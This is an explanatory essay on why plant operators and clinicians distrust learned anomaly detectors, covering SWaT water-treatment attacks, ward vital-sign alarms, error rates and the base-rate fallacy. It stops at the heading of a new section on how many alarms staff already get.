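# Why plant operators and clinicians distrust black-box anomaly detectors, and what checks would justify trusting their alarms

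## What does a learned anomaly detector do, and who answers its alarms?

An anomaly detector is software that compares incoming measurements with a description of normal behaviour and raises an alarm when the two diverge. Engineers have long written that description by hand, as fixed limits on single measurements. The developers of a learned detector instead fit a model, often a neural network, to recordings of normal operation, and the model scores how far new data depart from the recorded pattern. Developers build such detectors for industrial control systems (the computers, sensors and actuators that run a physical process such as a power grid, a water works or a chemical plant) and for hospitals, where the data are vital signs such as heart rate and breathing. In a plant, the operator who watches the process has to answer the alarms, and on a ward a nurse usually does.

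### A false water level

Much of the research on industrial detectors is based on one small plant. Secure Water Treatment, or SWaT, is a testbed at the Singapore University of Technology and Design that produces five gallons of treated water a minute in six stages, according to *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025). In the first stage, a sensor measures the water level in a tank and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer. The controller opens an inlet valve when the level falls to a low mark and closes it at a high mark. A pump draws water out whenever a second tank downstream runs low. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) describes what happens when an attacker falsifies the level reading. The valve stays shut, and the pump empties the tank, then runs dry until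 it breaks or someone intervenes.

A conventional limit alarm sounds when one measured value crosses a fixed bound. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) analyses a recorded attack that such an alarm could miss, in which the attackers held a tank's level reading at 700 mm and kept the pump running for 20 minutes. With limits at, say, 500 and 800 mm, the alarm would not sound. Only the combination is wrong, because water is leaving the tank and the level reading does not fall.

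The common learned design can catch a wrong combination because it predicts every signal from the recent history of all of them. Fung, Zeng and Bauer, in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, set out the steps ("ICS" stands for industrial control system). At time $t$ the plant's $m$ signals give a list of readings $x_t$. The model takes the previous $h$ lists and computes a prediction $\hat{x}_t$. The detector subtracts prediction from reading for each signal, squares the difference and averages:

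$$s_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(x_{t,j}-\hat{x}_{t,j}\right)^2, \qquad \text{alarm if } s_t > \tau$$

Here $s_t$ is the anomaly score and $\tau$ the threshold. Fung and colleagues set $h$ to 50 readings, or about 50 seconds of SWaT's history. They trained their neural networks on 80% of the attack-free data and set $\tau$ at the 99.95th percentile of the scores on the remaining 20%, so one normal reading in 2,000 crossed it. At one reading a second, that is about 43 crossings a day if the live plant behaves like the recorded one. The training data contain no attacks because labelled attacks are rare and a model trained on a few may not generalise to others.

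This example shows how the detector would process the false level, using invented numbers and only three signals. Each value is measured in standard deviations from that signal's normal average, so millimetres and flow rates can be compared. The true level is 580 mm and falling when the attacker changes the reading to 700 mm.

| Signal | Predicted | Observed | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
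| Tank level | −0.70 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.44 |
| Inflow | −1.00 | −0.90 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Outflow | 1.10 | 1.00 | −0.10 | 0.01 |

The squared differences add up to 1.46, and their average, 0.49, is the score. With a threshold of 0.10, the alarm sounds. A second earlier, with differences of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the score was 0.02. A more careful attacker would freeze the reading when the tank really holds 700 mm. The reading would then not jump, and the score could grow only as the level reading fails to follow the flows.

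Real plants have many more signals, which makes an error in one of them harder to detect. SWaT records 51, so the same squared error of 1.44 raises the average by 0.03 instead of 0.48. Averaging also smooths ordinary noise, so engineers can set a tighter threshold. But for independent noise, that gain grows only with the square root of the number of signals, while the dilution grows with the number itself. This dilution seems to have delayed detection of one SWaT attack. The attackers raised the reading of a chemical sensor, but that sensor's error was too small to trigger the alarm. One of the models that Fung and colleagues tested alarmed more than 100 seconds later, after other parts of the plant had reacted and the total error had climbed.

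The operator then receives a late alarm about the plant as a whole. Attribution methods, which rank the signals by how much each contributed to an alarm, try to add a location. *Alarm Management*, a summary by the consultancy exida of the industrial alarm standard ISA-18.2, defines an alarm as an indication to the operator of an abnormal condition that requires a timely response. A bare anomaly score can satisfy most of that definition, but a timely response is difficult because the operator first has to find out what to respond to. Several respondents in a small survey by Fung and colleagues described manual investigation and correction as following detection.

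### A fast heartbeat on a ward

On wards outside intensive care, nurses measure vital signs a few times a day. *Surveillance of high-risk early postsurgical patients for real-time detection of complications* (Posthuma, Breteler and colleagues, 2024) reports a Dutch trial in which surgical patients wore an adhesive patch that measured heart rate, breathing rate and temperature every two minutes. If the heart rate stayed below 40 or above 120 beats a minute for more than 14 minutes, the nurse's handheld device sounded an alert. A breathing rate under 8 or over 24 a minute, or a temperature above 39.0 °C, also triggered the alert.

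The nurse then had to judge whether the alarm needed further action. It might not if, for example, the patient's heart was beating fast because of physiotherapy. In other cases the nurse took a full set of measurements and calculated a Modified Early Warning Score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs. An abnormal score set off the hospital's escalation steps. Many hospitals keep a rapid response team for this purpose, which *Assessing Clinical Impressions of Early Warning Score Integration* describes as a group of nurses, respiratory therapists and physicians with expertise in critical care.

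The patch system is a set of limit alarms with a delay, but other systems use more elaborate scores. *Comparing Continuous with Periodic Vital Sign Scoring for Clinical Deterioration* describes the Visensia Safety Index, a commercial product that combines at least three of four vital signs into one number and alarms at 3 or above. The RAPID index, described in *Wireless monitoring and real-time adaptive predictive indicator of deterioration*, is the most similar to the SWaT detector. It measures how far a patient's heart rate, breathing and blood oxygen stray from the pattern expected from that patient's recent data. Its developers, who call it an "index of surprise", trained it on 410 monitoring sessions from patients who did not deteriorate.

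Few ward studies cover learned detectors of this kind. Dong and Yang (2026), in *From perception to response*, reviewed 32 studies of wearable monitoring on wards and found only one that developed a prediction model. They did not design their search to find such models, so the true number is probably higher. Most ward wearables come with thresholds on single vital signs, according to *Feasibility of wireless continuous monitoring of vital signs without using alarms*. Much of what researchers know about nurses and alarms therefore concerns limit alarms.

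### Three different things called anomalies

The word "anomaly" covers three problems, and papers on all three use much the same mathematics. In the first, the readings are accurate and the thing they measure has changed, as when a pump wears out or a patient develops an infection. In the second, an attacker has altered the readings, as in the water tank. In the third, the readings are fine but the network traffic is unusual, for example when a device contacts an address it does not need to contact.

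A prediction-error detector gives the same alarm for a leaking tank as for a falsified level reading, so the person answering it has to work out which has happened. Researchers make this distinction beforehand, when they decide what counts as normal. *DSTAN-Med* (2026), for example, tests a detector of falsified patient readings. The recordings contained no labelled attacks, so the detector's developers injected artificial ones, in four shapes and five severities. One of their datasets covers 3,643 intensive-care patients, whose unaltered readings serve as the normal class, although a detector of deterioration would have to raise the alarm on many of the same readings. The industrial evidence on manipulated readings is somewhat better, because SWaT's staff carried out their attacks on a running plant and recorded how the water and the controllers responded.

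Traffic detectors use different data. The one in *A Tsetlin Machine-driven Intrusion Detection System for Next-Generation IoMT Security* (2026) takes its features from the inbound and outbound traffic of connected medical devices (the "Internet of Medical Things", or IoMT). Fung and colleagues point out that a signal in a plant corresponds to a physical component, so an operator who learns which signal looks wrong knows where to check, whereas the features of a traffic detector need interpreting first. Some datasets combine both kinds of data, such as the one in *On the Performance of Cyber-Biomedical Features for Intrusion Detection in Healthcare 5.0* (2025), which has 35 measures of network traffic and 8 patient measurements such as heart rate and oxygen saturation. If a detector trained on all 43 measures raises an alarm, it isn't obvious who should receive it.

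The Contec CMS8000 bedside monitor shows why a hospital needs to know what a detector monitors. In *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025), the FDA, the US medical-device regulator, warned that the monitor gathers patient data and sends them out of the hospital once it is connected to the internet. *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor*, a fact sheet from the US cyber-security agency CISA, reports a hidden function with a hard-coded network address in all three software versions that the agency's analysts examined. A detector monitoring the patient would have raised no alarm, since the heart rate on the screen could be correct. A detector monitoring the device's traffic might have picked up the connection. A nurse should answer alarms from the first detector, and a security team should answer those from the second. The FDA also gave the two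 groups separate advice. It asked clinicians to look for mismatches between the displayed vital signs and the patient's actual state, and told hospital IT and security staff to cut the monitor's network connections as well.

### Where the detector sits, and who the "operator" is

The Purdue model divides an industrial control system into levels. Level 0 consists of sensors and actuators, and level 1 of controllers like the one that opens SWaT's inlet valve. Level 2 contains the control room's screens and supervisory software, and level 3 contains site-wide systems such as the historian, a database of past process data. Levels 4 and 5 are the company's business networks. The American and Australian cyber-security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, list uses for learned models at every level in their guidance for infrastructure companies: small pre-trained detectors inside controllers, models at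 level 2 that alert operators to early signs of equipment trouble, maintenance forecasts at level 3, and threat detection across plant and office data at the top levels. The level largely determines who answers an alarm. A level 2 alarm goes to the person running the process, while one from the business network is more likely to reach a security analyst who is unfamiliar with the equipment.

The guidance also uses "operator" in two senses. In "owners and operators" it means companies, but in a warning that alarm errors distract operators it means people at screens. It is better to call the company the owner. The owner buys the detector, negotiates with the vendor and pays for downtime, while the operator gets the alarm in the middle of a night shift, and a detector can suit one of them and not the other. Surveys also use the word loosely. The survey of "ICS operators" by Fung and colleagues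 had seven respondents, including security engineers, a consultant, a chief information security officer and one supervisor of operators, who worked with unmanned vehicles. Their views are useful, but they are mostly those of people who design and secure these systems. Hospitals divide the roles too. In some of the trials that Dong and Yang reviewed, nurses received the alerts and junior doctors still made the treatment decisions.

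### Two kinds of black box

People who call a detector a black box may mean that its vendor keeps the workings secret. Owners can negotiate for disclosure, and CISA and ASD's ACSC advise them to seek contracts in which vendors give explicit details of the AI features in their products and say where the models come from.

They may also mean that nobody can follow how the model gets from input to alarm, even with full access to it. Fung and colleagues assume access to the model's inputs, outputs and parameters, and their networks are tiny by current standards, with two layers of 64 units. An operator still can't tell from the parameters why the alarm went off, which is why they did the study. No contract clause can fix this, but the problem doesn't affect every learned detector. One model in the same study predicts each signal as a weighted sum of that signal's own last ten values, and an engineer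 can read the weights. It would be a black box only if the vendor refused to disclose it.

### Counting errors

Suppose a detector runs for 1,000 hours, of which 20 contain a real event (the numbers are again invented).

| | Real event | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| No alarm | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real events that the detector catches, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal stretches in which it raises an alarm, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision, which medicine calls positive predictive value, is the share of alarms that point to a real event, here 18 of 67, or 27%. Developers tend to quote the first two figures, but precision is how often the person answering an alarm finds a real event.

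All three depend on what one counts. Fung and colleagues credit a model with detecting an attack if a single reading during the attack crosses the threshold, which is generous when an attack lasts 20 minutes. On wards, the difficulty is often deciding which alerts to include in the denominator. One study in Dong and Yang's review logged 972 alerts from a patch system with fixed limits, of which 878 were technical and 94 physiological. Reviewers judged 33 of the physiological alerts true, 41 false and 20 impossible to decide. Precision is therefore 35% for physiological alerts, 45% if one excludes the undecided cases, or 3% for all alerts. One cannot calculate sensitivity from such a log because it omits events that raised no alarm.

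Verification is checking, by test or by proof, that a detector meets a stated requirement, such as a false-alarm rate under 5% on last year's recordings. Validation is checking that a detector which meets its requirement does its job in the place where people will use it. Before the trial by Posthuma and colleagues, tests had put the patch's average error below one heartbeat and one breath a minute. Those tests were verification, though Posthuma and colleagues say "validated", since people use the two terms loosely. The trial was validation because it tested whether patients on monitored wards had less disability three months after surgery.

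### What a wrong response costs

Plant operators fear that a false alarm will lead to an unneeded shutdown. The SWaT attack on the chemical sensor caused such a shutdown, because the false reading made the plant stop its reverse-osmosis sequence. CISA and ASD's ACSC list unnecessary downtime and safety incidents among the effects of alarm errors, and in their example of a maintenance model, an error causes a part to be replaced too early. If a detector misses an event, a pump can run dry, a tank can overflow or a reactor can overheat.

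When an alarm on a ward is false, a nurse has to walk to the bedside, but can usually see there whether the patient is ill. The greater danger is that someone treats the patient based on the number alone. CISA warned that a malfunctioning monitor could lead to an improper response to a patient's vital signs, which might mean giving a drug the patient does not need. A missed deterioration can lead to an intensive-care admission that earlier treatment would have prevented. Plant operators find it harder to check an alarm themselves because they cannot see inside a pipe. The agencies suggest training them to compare a model's output with other sensors and with their own senses.

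Security teams can also cause harm by acting on a false alarm. The FDA advised users who relied on remote viewing of a Contec monitor to unplug it and stop using it. The manufacturer's July 2025 patch removed the monitor's networking, so only someone in the room can read the vital signs. If a security team does the same to a healthy monitor because of a false alarm about its network traffic, staff lose the remote view of a patient who may need remote monitoring.

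## Do operators and clinicians really resist these detectors, and what reasons do they give?

Interviews and surveys provide fairly good evidence that industrial operators resist learned detectors. Few plants use them, and some people ignore the alarms they get. The evidence that operators resist because the detectors are opaque is patchy, since most of the complaints would apply equally to a model whose every step the user could read. Developers nevertheless often assume that opacity is the reason. Communications of the ACM's *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks*, for example, reports on University of Bristol researchers who added explanations to an intrusion detector to encourage operators to adopt machine learning.

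### How many companies use them?

*Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2025) starts from the observation that plants rarely use AI-based attack detectors, for reasons that were unclear. In a neighbouring field, Steidl, Dornauer and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 people at 12 companies for *How Industry Tackles Anomalies during Runtime*. They asked about finding faults in running software, such as a memory leak that crashed an application after some days. All 15 used rules that their companies had written, such as a fixed limit on memory use. Only two companies had built their own AI detectors, although 80% of the industry papers that Steidl and colleagues collected from the previous three years described self-built AI. Four more companies had bought a commercial detector. Half of the 12 companies therefore used some form of learned detection alongside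 their rules, so the group had not rejected it outright.

Seven interviewees preferred rules, mostly because common monitoring tools already collect the measurements and let an engineer attach a rule to any of them. Some added that rules need less computing power and no retraining, and that they catch faults almost at once. Opacity was not among the reasons given. But eight interviewees said that good rules take time and expertise to write and may miss whatever their writer did not foresee. At one company, a rule checked for "sudo", a command that runs a program with administrator rights, and missed people who used the similar command "su".

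Most of these companies worked in finance, web services or software, and only one interviewee tested the kind of programmable controller that runs a plant. A false alarm about a slow website also has less serious consequences than one about a reactor. The study is better evidence of how engineers choose between rules and learned models than of what happens in control rooms.

A company may also do without a detector for reasons unrelated to trust. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded from a workshop that differences in resources between infrastructure providers strongly affect how likely they are to adopt AI. A small water company, for example, may have nobody who could install a detector.

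### Whom did the researchers ask?

Fung and colleagues held 18 interviews. Their subtitle mentions "the Operators' Perspective", but they describe the interviewees as practitioners who work on protecting industrial control systems. A poster from the same project, *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* by Fung, Zeng and Bauer, lists them as engineers, vendors and consultants, among others. They know why an owner turned a product down or why a pilot ended, but few are likely to have answered an alarm alone on a night shift.

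Researchers struggle to get people to talk about security in plants. Asiri, Arunasalam and colleagues (2025), in *Frontline responders*, approached ten experts for interviews or focus groups. All ten refused, citing company privacy policies, the risk of revealing weaknesses and data-protection law. Asiri and colleagues then switched to anonymous online surveys. They invited 76 people to the first, and 32 took part, including some academics. The second got 20 responses from the 55 industry professionals invited. Many of those who declined the first survey considered its content too sensitive, so owners with strict secrecy rules are probably under-represented.

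The most direct statement about control-room staff comes from Tan and Hoffmann (2026), researchers at ABB, which supplies automation equipment to plants. In *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector*, they write that plant operators and maintenance technicians "will turn off software systems at the first incident" if the output is false and the users cannot explain it, and that people who know their machines well are reluctant to accept black-box support. ABB's staff presumably hear such complaints from customers, but Tan and Hoffmann do not count how many systems were switched off. They also present explainable AI as a way to win acceptance, so they have some interest in describing the problem as a lack of explanation.

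### False alarms that nobody can diagnose

The clearest report of people ignoring a detector comes from the software companies. Five interviewees in the study by Steidl and colleagues used a commercial AI detector, and all five complained about false positives. Three of them, at two companies, received an email whenever the detector found a possible anomaly, and they started ignoring the emails after enough false alarms.

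Their distrust came from experience with the alarms. They might have tolerated more alarms if each email had made clear what was wrong, but the interviews do not separate the effect of false alarms from that of unexplained ones. Tan and Hoffmann do not separate them either, since the operators they describe switch a system off when its output is both false and unexplained.

A clear display makes false alarms quicker to dismiss, though it doesn't make them rarer. In an invented example, a technician flushes a pipe and the detector raises a false alarm. If the screen names the flow in that pipe, the operator remembers the flushing and dismisses the alarm in ten seconds. If the screen shows only a score of 0.49, the operator may spend twenty minutes looking through the plant's readings. Operators who lose less time to each false alarm are less likely to switch the detector off.

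Diagnosing alarms was already difficult before anyone added a learned detector. In interviews, Fung and colleagues found that practitioners often struggle with tasks beyond detection, such as diagnosis. Their poster divides alarm work into three stages: staff set up the detection system before an incident, diagnose and respond to alarms during it, and use the stored alarms afterwards to improve the system. A learned detector helps with detection but adds to the work of diagnosis, because it does not identify the sensor or actuator that an attacker has manipulated, as the group noted in an earlier attribution study. Fung and colleagues propose building AI tools for the other stages too.

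The surveys by Asiri and colleagues support the same conclusion. The researchers asked about indicators of compromise, which are traces that suggest an intruder, such as unusual outbound traffic or a changed control program. Of the 32 people in the first survey, 30 said that being unable to tell legitimate from malicious activity was a security gap, 27 said that staff lack thorough knowledge of how the systems work, and 24 said that staff do not know where to find the evidence. Knowing how a detector produced its score would not tell an analyst whether an attack or a failing part had changed the reading.

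In the second survey, 18 of the 20 respondents said that someone must validate automated alarms by hand before taking further action. Respondents also reported alarm overload and desensitisation, in which people stop reacting because so many alarms arrive. Twelve of the 20 considered human analysts more effective than automated systems at detecting anomalies, but they were rating their own profession, and even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from 36% to 81%. Asiri and colleagues interpret the answer as a comparison with signature-based systems, which look for known attack patterns, so it is weak evidence about learned detectors.

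### Missing data and locked equipment

Fung and colleagues name limited data collection as one of the barriers to AI in plants. A learned detector needs a long record of normal operation, and a plant may never have stored one. Tan and Hoffmann add that engineers adapt each machine to its purpose, so a developer cannot simply pool data from machines of the same type. At one of the software companies, a participant tried a clustering method, which groups similar readings. It found irregular patterns reasonably well, but the company thought shortcomings in the training data left it unready for production.

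The devices closest to the process are among the hardest to collect security data from. Asiri and colleagues asked the 32 respondents to rate six sources of data, including field devices such as programmable logic controllers. Of these respondents, 24 said field device data take a lot of effort to collect, and 31 said the data are highly volatile, meaning they disappear unless someone captures them quickly. Only five considered these data highly valuable, while all 32 considered network traffic highly valuable. One respondent to the second survey complained that devices at levels 0 and 1 of the Purdue model keep no useful security logs, such as the network addresses of the computers that connected to them. An analyst can see that a valve closed at the wrong moment but may have no record of who gave the command.

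Contracts can make the gap worse. Another respondent said that staff are not allowed to log on to devices that belong to third parties, such as Schneider and Siemens, and need the suppliers' approval to install security tools on them. An owner could therefore have the full code of a learned model and still have no right to inspect the controller that produced its data.

The people Fung and colleagues interviewed also had little trust in vendor technology. Secrecy could explain part of this, but vendors have given customers other reasons for doubt. One of Asiri's respondents described security tools that are "plug-and-play" but lack proper tuning and a baseline of what is normal. Tan and Hoffmann write that industrial customers are used to hardware and software that behave the same way for five or ten years or more, while AI brings variable output, uncertain behaviour over its lifetime and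 possibly variable computing costs. Publishing the model would not remove that worry, since a fully documented detector can still behave differently after each retraining.

### Attacks that grid engineers doubt

An attack detector is only useful if the attacks can happen, and power grid experts disagree about which ones can. Singer, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on Inconsistencies in Grid Cybersecurity*, surveyed 18 experts and found disagreement about several well-studied threats, including MadIoT, in which an attacker takes over many high-wattage appliances and uses them to change electricity demand. According to a Carnegie Mellon University account by Bauer, Pileggi and Sekar, the original analysis suggested that a 2% jump in demand could cause a blackout. Later work found no effect at 1% and very little at 10%.

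Singer and colleagues traced such conflicts to researchers' models. Some studies simulate grids that would not meet normal reliability standards, or leave out protective steps such as automatic load shedding, in which the grid disconnects some customers to keep power on for the rest. Others assume that an attacker controls every sensor or breaker in a region. When Singer and colleagues corrected these problems, MadIoT attacks became much less feasible, while taking over substation circuit breakers became more feasible if the grid was already in an emergency. A practitioner who dismisses academic attack scenarios as unrealistic would therefore be right about MadIoT attacks but possibly wrong about breaker takeovers.

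The survey did not ask about detectors, so its connection to them is an inference. Developers often test detectors on simulated attacks, and an engineer who thinks an attack is impossible has little reason to be impressed when a detector catches it. Explaining the detector's output would not help, because the engineer objects to the test. *Cybersecurity in the Smart Grid* (Meyer et al., 2022), which interviewed 18 European grid organisations, also found a contrast between research and practice.

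### More work, and fears for the job

Staff have to maintain a detector as well as respond to its alarms. One of Asiri's respondents described adjusting the rules of an intrusion-detection system one day and discussing pressure tolerances with process engineers the next. If staff must also validate nearly every alarm by hand, a new detector adds work for people who already have a plant to run. The rules at the software companies also took a lot of work, but the engineers had at least chosen what to detect.

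Tan and Hoffmann also report that workers and works councils, elected bodies that represent employees in countries such as Germany, fear that AI systems will invade their privacy, monitor them or replace them. These fears are reasonable to the extent that a detector's record of how a process departs from normal also shows how the person on shift handled it. An explanation of the alarm might increase the worry if it identifies the operator's own valve commands as the cause. Management would have to agree with staff on how it may use such records.

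### Who answers for the decision?

The strongest argument against opaque detectors is that they can leave operators responsible for decisions they can't explain. An operator who shuts down a plant has to justify it afterwards. If the shutdown followed a limit alarm, the operator can explain that the pressure passed a fixed limit at which the procedure calls for a shutdown. But if all the operator had was an anomaly score, they can say only that the model raised an alarm, which gives colleagues no reason they can check. The operator bears the responsibility for that decision unless the owner has told staff in advance to act on such alarms.

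Ignoring the alarm is also risky for the operator. If the pump then breaks, the log will contain a warning that the operator didn't act on. Without the detector, the same failure would have counted as bad luck. An operator may therefore reasonably prefer no detector to one that is right more often than wrong, because the detector records missed chances without giving the operator grounds to act on them.

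How much this matters depends on the response. A nurse who gets an alarm can examine the patient and decide what to do from the findings. An opaque alarm needs little justification if it only sends someone to look, but it needs much more if the response is a drug or an emergency shutdown, particularly when nobody can check the alarm by other means. In Asiri's second survey, 19 of the 20 respondents supported keeping a human involved in detecting and analysing signs of intrusion, which suggests they want such a check.

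Operators could defend acting on an alarm without understanding the model if the detector had a good record in the same plant and they had written instructions on how to respond. Doctors similarly act on laboratory results without being able to reconstruct the chemistry, and they can defend this because the test has a known error rate and the hospital has approved its use. A readable model is not enough by itself, because the weights of a linear model show how it reached a score but not that shutting down was the right response.

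Opacity remains a problem even when a detector has a good record, because the record describes average performance and the operator has to defend a single decision. For example, a technician may have replaced a sensor earlier that day, so the detector has no earlier data from the new one. An operator who could see that the alarm came from that sensor would have a good reason to distrust it. Without that information, the operator has only the average, which may not apply.

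### Hospitals that accept a black box

Doctors and nurses have also been slow to adopt accurate models. According to *What Clinicians Want* (2019), accuracy is not necessarily enough for clinical staff to use and endorse a system routinely, and pilots of models for cardiac arrest and sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) showed that sustained use was harder to achieve than expected. The paper presents explainable models as a possible remedy and uses surveys to find out which explanations clinicians need. Such surveys can help developers decide what to display, but they are less suited to finding out whether clinicians would use a good detector without an explanation, because people asked which explanations they need will tend to name some.

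At least one hospital system has introduced a model that its users could not follow. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019) describes Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning tool that Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, first introduced in its adult emergency department. Duke Health paid for all of the tool's development, validation and integration. The project team thanks four doctors by name for enthusiastically supporting its introduction in the department. This is the team's own account of its supporters, and it doesn't show how the nurses and doctors on shift responded to the tool. Still, it suggests that some clinicians will support a model they cannot see into.

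Medicine might be more tolerant of opaque detectors than its reputation suggests, because doctors already treat bodies they only partly understand and prescribe some drugs, such as lithium for bipolar disorder, without knowing exactly how they work. They rely on trials showing that patients who take the drug do better than patients who do not. Anyone who defends an opaque detector by pointing to lithium therefore accepts that the detector should have comparable evidence behind it, and many detectors have not been through anything like a drug trial.

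Clinicians can also check an unexplained alarm by examining the patient, but operators cannot look inside a sealed reactor. Explanations should therefore matter more in plants than in hospitals, although most public debate about black boxes is about medicine.

### Which complaints would a transparent model remove?

One way to sort the reasons is to imagine replacing a neural network with a weighted sum whose weights any engineer can read, with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate. The last column of the table gives the likely effect on each complaint, which is a judgement because none of these studies tested this replacement.

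| Complaint | Where it appears | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | Steidl and colleagues, Asiri and colleagues | Just as many, but quicker to dismiss |
| No diagnosis | Fung and colleagues, Asiri and colleagues | Staff see which signal looks wrong, but still have to find the cause |
| Responsibility for the decision | The argument above | Easier to justify, but the same person answers for it |
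| Distrust of vendors | Fung and colleagues | Less secrecy about the model, but equipment stays locked |
| Poor data | Fung and colleagues, Asiri and colleagues | No change |
| Disruption of work | Tan and Hoffmann, Asiri and colleagues | Little change |
| Unrealistic attack scenarios | Singer and colleagues | No change |

Hospitals have in effect already tried transparent detectors, because a limit alarm is about as easy to understand as a detector can be. Any nurse could have understood the fixed limits in the patch study that Dong and Yang reviewed, yet most of the alerts in that study were technical. The software engineers could also read all their own rules, but the rules still missed faults that nobody had foreseen.

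A detector's opacity does the most harm when an alarm is doubtful and the person who gets it has no other way to check it. That person then takes longer to dismiss a false alarm and finds it harder to act on a true one. Developers usually describe a broader problem, but this one may come up on every shift in a plant.

Nunes, Kayan and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting user-centred design to secure industrial control systems*, interviewed industry experts to make a machine-learned defence more likely to be used in a real plant. Fung and colleagues, who also consulted users, recommend that vendors demonstrate their models' transparency through interactive pilot projects. In a pilot, engineers could replay the week in which a pump failed and see when the alarm would have sounded. They could also falsify a reading themselves, count the false alarms during a normal month and find out which sensors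 nobody had been recording. Such a pilot would address several of the complaints in the table, including some unrelated to opacity. It would not settle who is to blame for a wrong shutdown, so the owner still has to write down which actions an operator may take based on the alarm alone.

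## Why can an accurate detector still give mostly false alarms?

The detector whose emails the software engineers stopped reading may have judged nearly every stretch of data correctly. If real events are rare, a detector that wrongly flags only 1% of normal data can still give far more false alarms than true ones, because there is so much normal data.

Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, gives the exact relation. Suppose a detector scores $N$ stretches of data, and a share $p$ of them contain a real event. With sensitivity $s$, it gives $psN$ true alarms. With false-alarm rate $f$, it also gives $(1-p)fN$ false alarms on the normal stretches. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms gives the precision, and $N$ cancels:

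$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

Dividing true alarms by false alarms makes it easier to see what matters:

$$\frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{s}{f}$$

The first fraction depends on the plant or ward, and the second depends on the detector. Raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% improves the ratio by only a ninth, while halving the false-alarm rate doubles it.

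### One attack in 525,600 minutes

If a plant suffers one attack a year and its detector decides once a minute whether to raise an alarm, the detector makes 525,600 decisions a year. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it gives about 5,256 false alarms a year, or 14 a day, against one real attack. Its precision is about 0.02%, even though it is correct in about 99% of the minutes. Reducing false alarms to one a week would require a rate near 0.01%, and the operator would still answer 52 false alarms for every attack.

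A false-alarm rate means little unless the developer also states how often the detector checks for anomalies. Fung and colleagues set their SWaT threshold for a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. Their detector checks every second, so it would give three times as many false alarms a day as one with a 1% rate that checks every minute.

These counts overstate the operator's work, because neighbouring minutes resemble each other. If a technician flushes a pipe for 20 minutes, the detector may raise an alarm every minute, but the operator has only one episode to deal with. If false alarms came in runs of 20 minutes on average, the 5,256 false minutes would make about 263 episodes a year, or five a week. Even then, only one episode in 264 would be an attack.

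Axelsson (2000), *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, is usually cited as the source of this argument in computer security, though Axelsson credits the idea to earlier work by Matthews. He imagined a small computer network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so one record in 50,000 is part of an intrusion. Even if the detector catches every intrusion record and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, only 66% of its alarms are true. Cutting sensitivity to 70% lowers that figure only to 58%. Axelsson then grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, security staff would get 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms would be true.

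Axelsson assumed these frequencies because he found it hard to get figures on real intrusion attempts. Two a day is also very high for a plant, so his example understates the problem there. He conceded that the example may not fit anomaly detectors well, because an attack can affect more of the data than he assumed. A 20-minute attack on a plant gives the detector 20 chances to catch it, which raises sensitivity but doesn't reduce false alarms during the rest of the year.

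### The same detector on a ward

Deterioration on a ward is much more common than an attack on a plant. Suppose 5% of 1,000 patients deteriorate, and the detector makes one decision about each patient. In the table, the detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% in both settings.

| | Plant | Ward |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 525,600 minutes | 1,000 patients |
| Real events | 1 | 50 |
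| True alarms expected | 0.9 | 45 |
| False alarms expected | 5,256 | 9.5 |
| Precision | 0.02% | 83% |

A nurse would find this detector excellent and an operator would find it useless, although it's the same detector.

Part of the ward's advantage comes from making only one decision per patient. Suppose instead that the detector scored each patient every hour for three days, making 72 decisions per patient. If its errors were independent, 51% of the patients who stay well, or about 490 people, would get at least one false alarm. Even if the detector caught all 50 patients who deteriorate, only about 9% of the patients with an alarm would be deteriorating. In practice, errors tend to recur in the same patients, so the true figure would be higher than 9% but well below 83%.

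In real records, the mix of patients strongly affects what share of alarms are false. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* (Gim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial intensive-care model made by VUNO, where Gim works. One test compared 107 patients who had a cardiac arrest with 107 similar patients who did not. The model flagged 88 of the first group and 5 of the second, so 95% of the flagged patients had an arrest.

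They also ran the model on 30,487 admissions at another hospital, where only 1.58% of the scored moments fell within the 12 hours before an arrest. When one of these moments was paired at random with any other moment, the model still gave the pre-arrest moment the higher score about 96% of the time. At the same threshold as before, its false-alarm rate was under 3%, but its precision was 33%. The rarity of arrests does not explain the whole gap between this figure and the 95%, because the 95% was calculated per patient rather than per moment. However, putting 1.58% into the formula, with the 80% sensitivity that Gim and colleagues measured, gives the same 33%.

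Even that figure excludes some early high scores. If a patient had an arrest on Friday, Gim and colleagues counted a high score on Wednesday as neither right nor wrong. When they counted such scores as false alarms, precision fell to 13%. A nurse might well welcome a warning two days early, but the model is supposed to predict arrests within 12 hours.

### How many alarms do staff already get?

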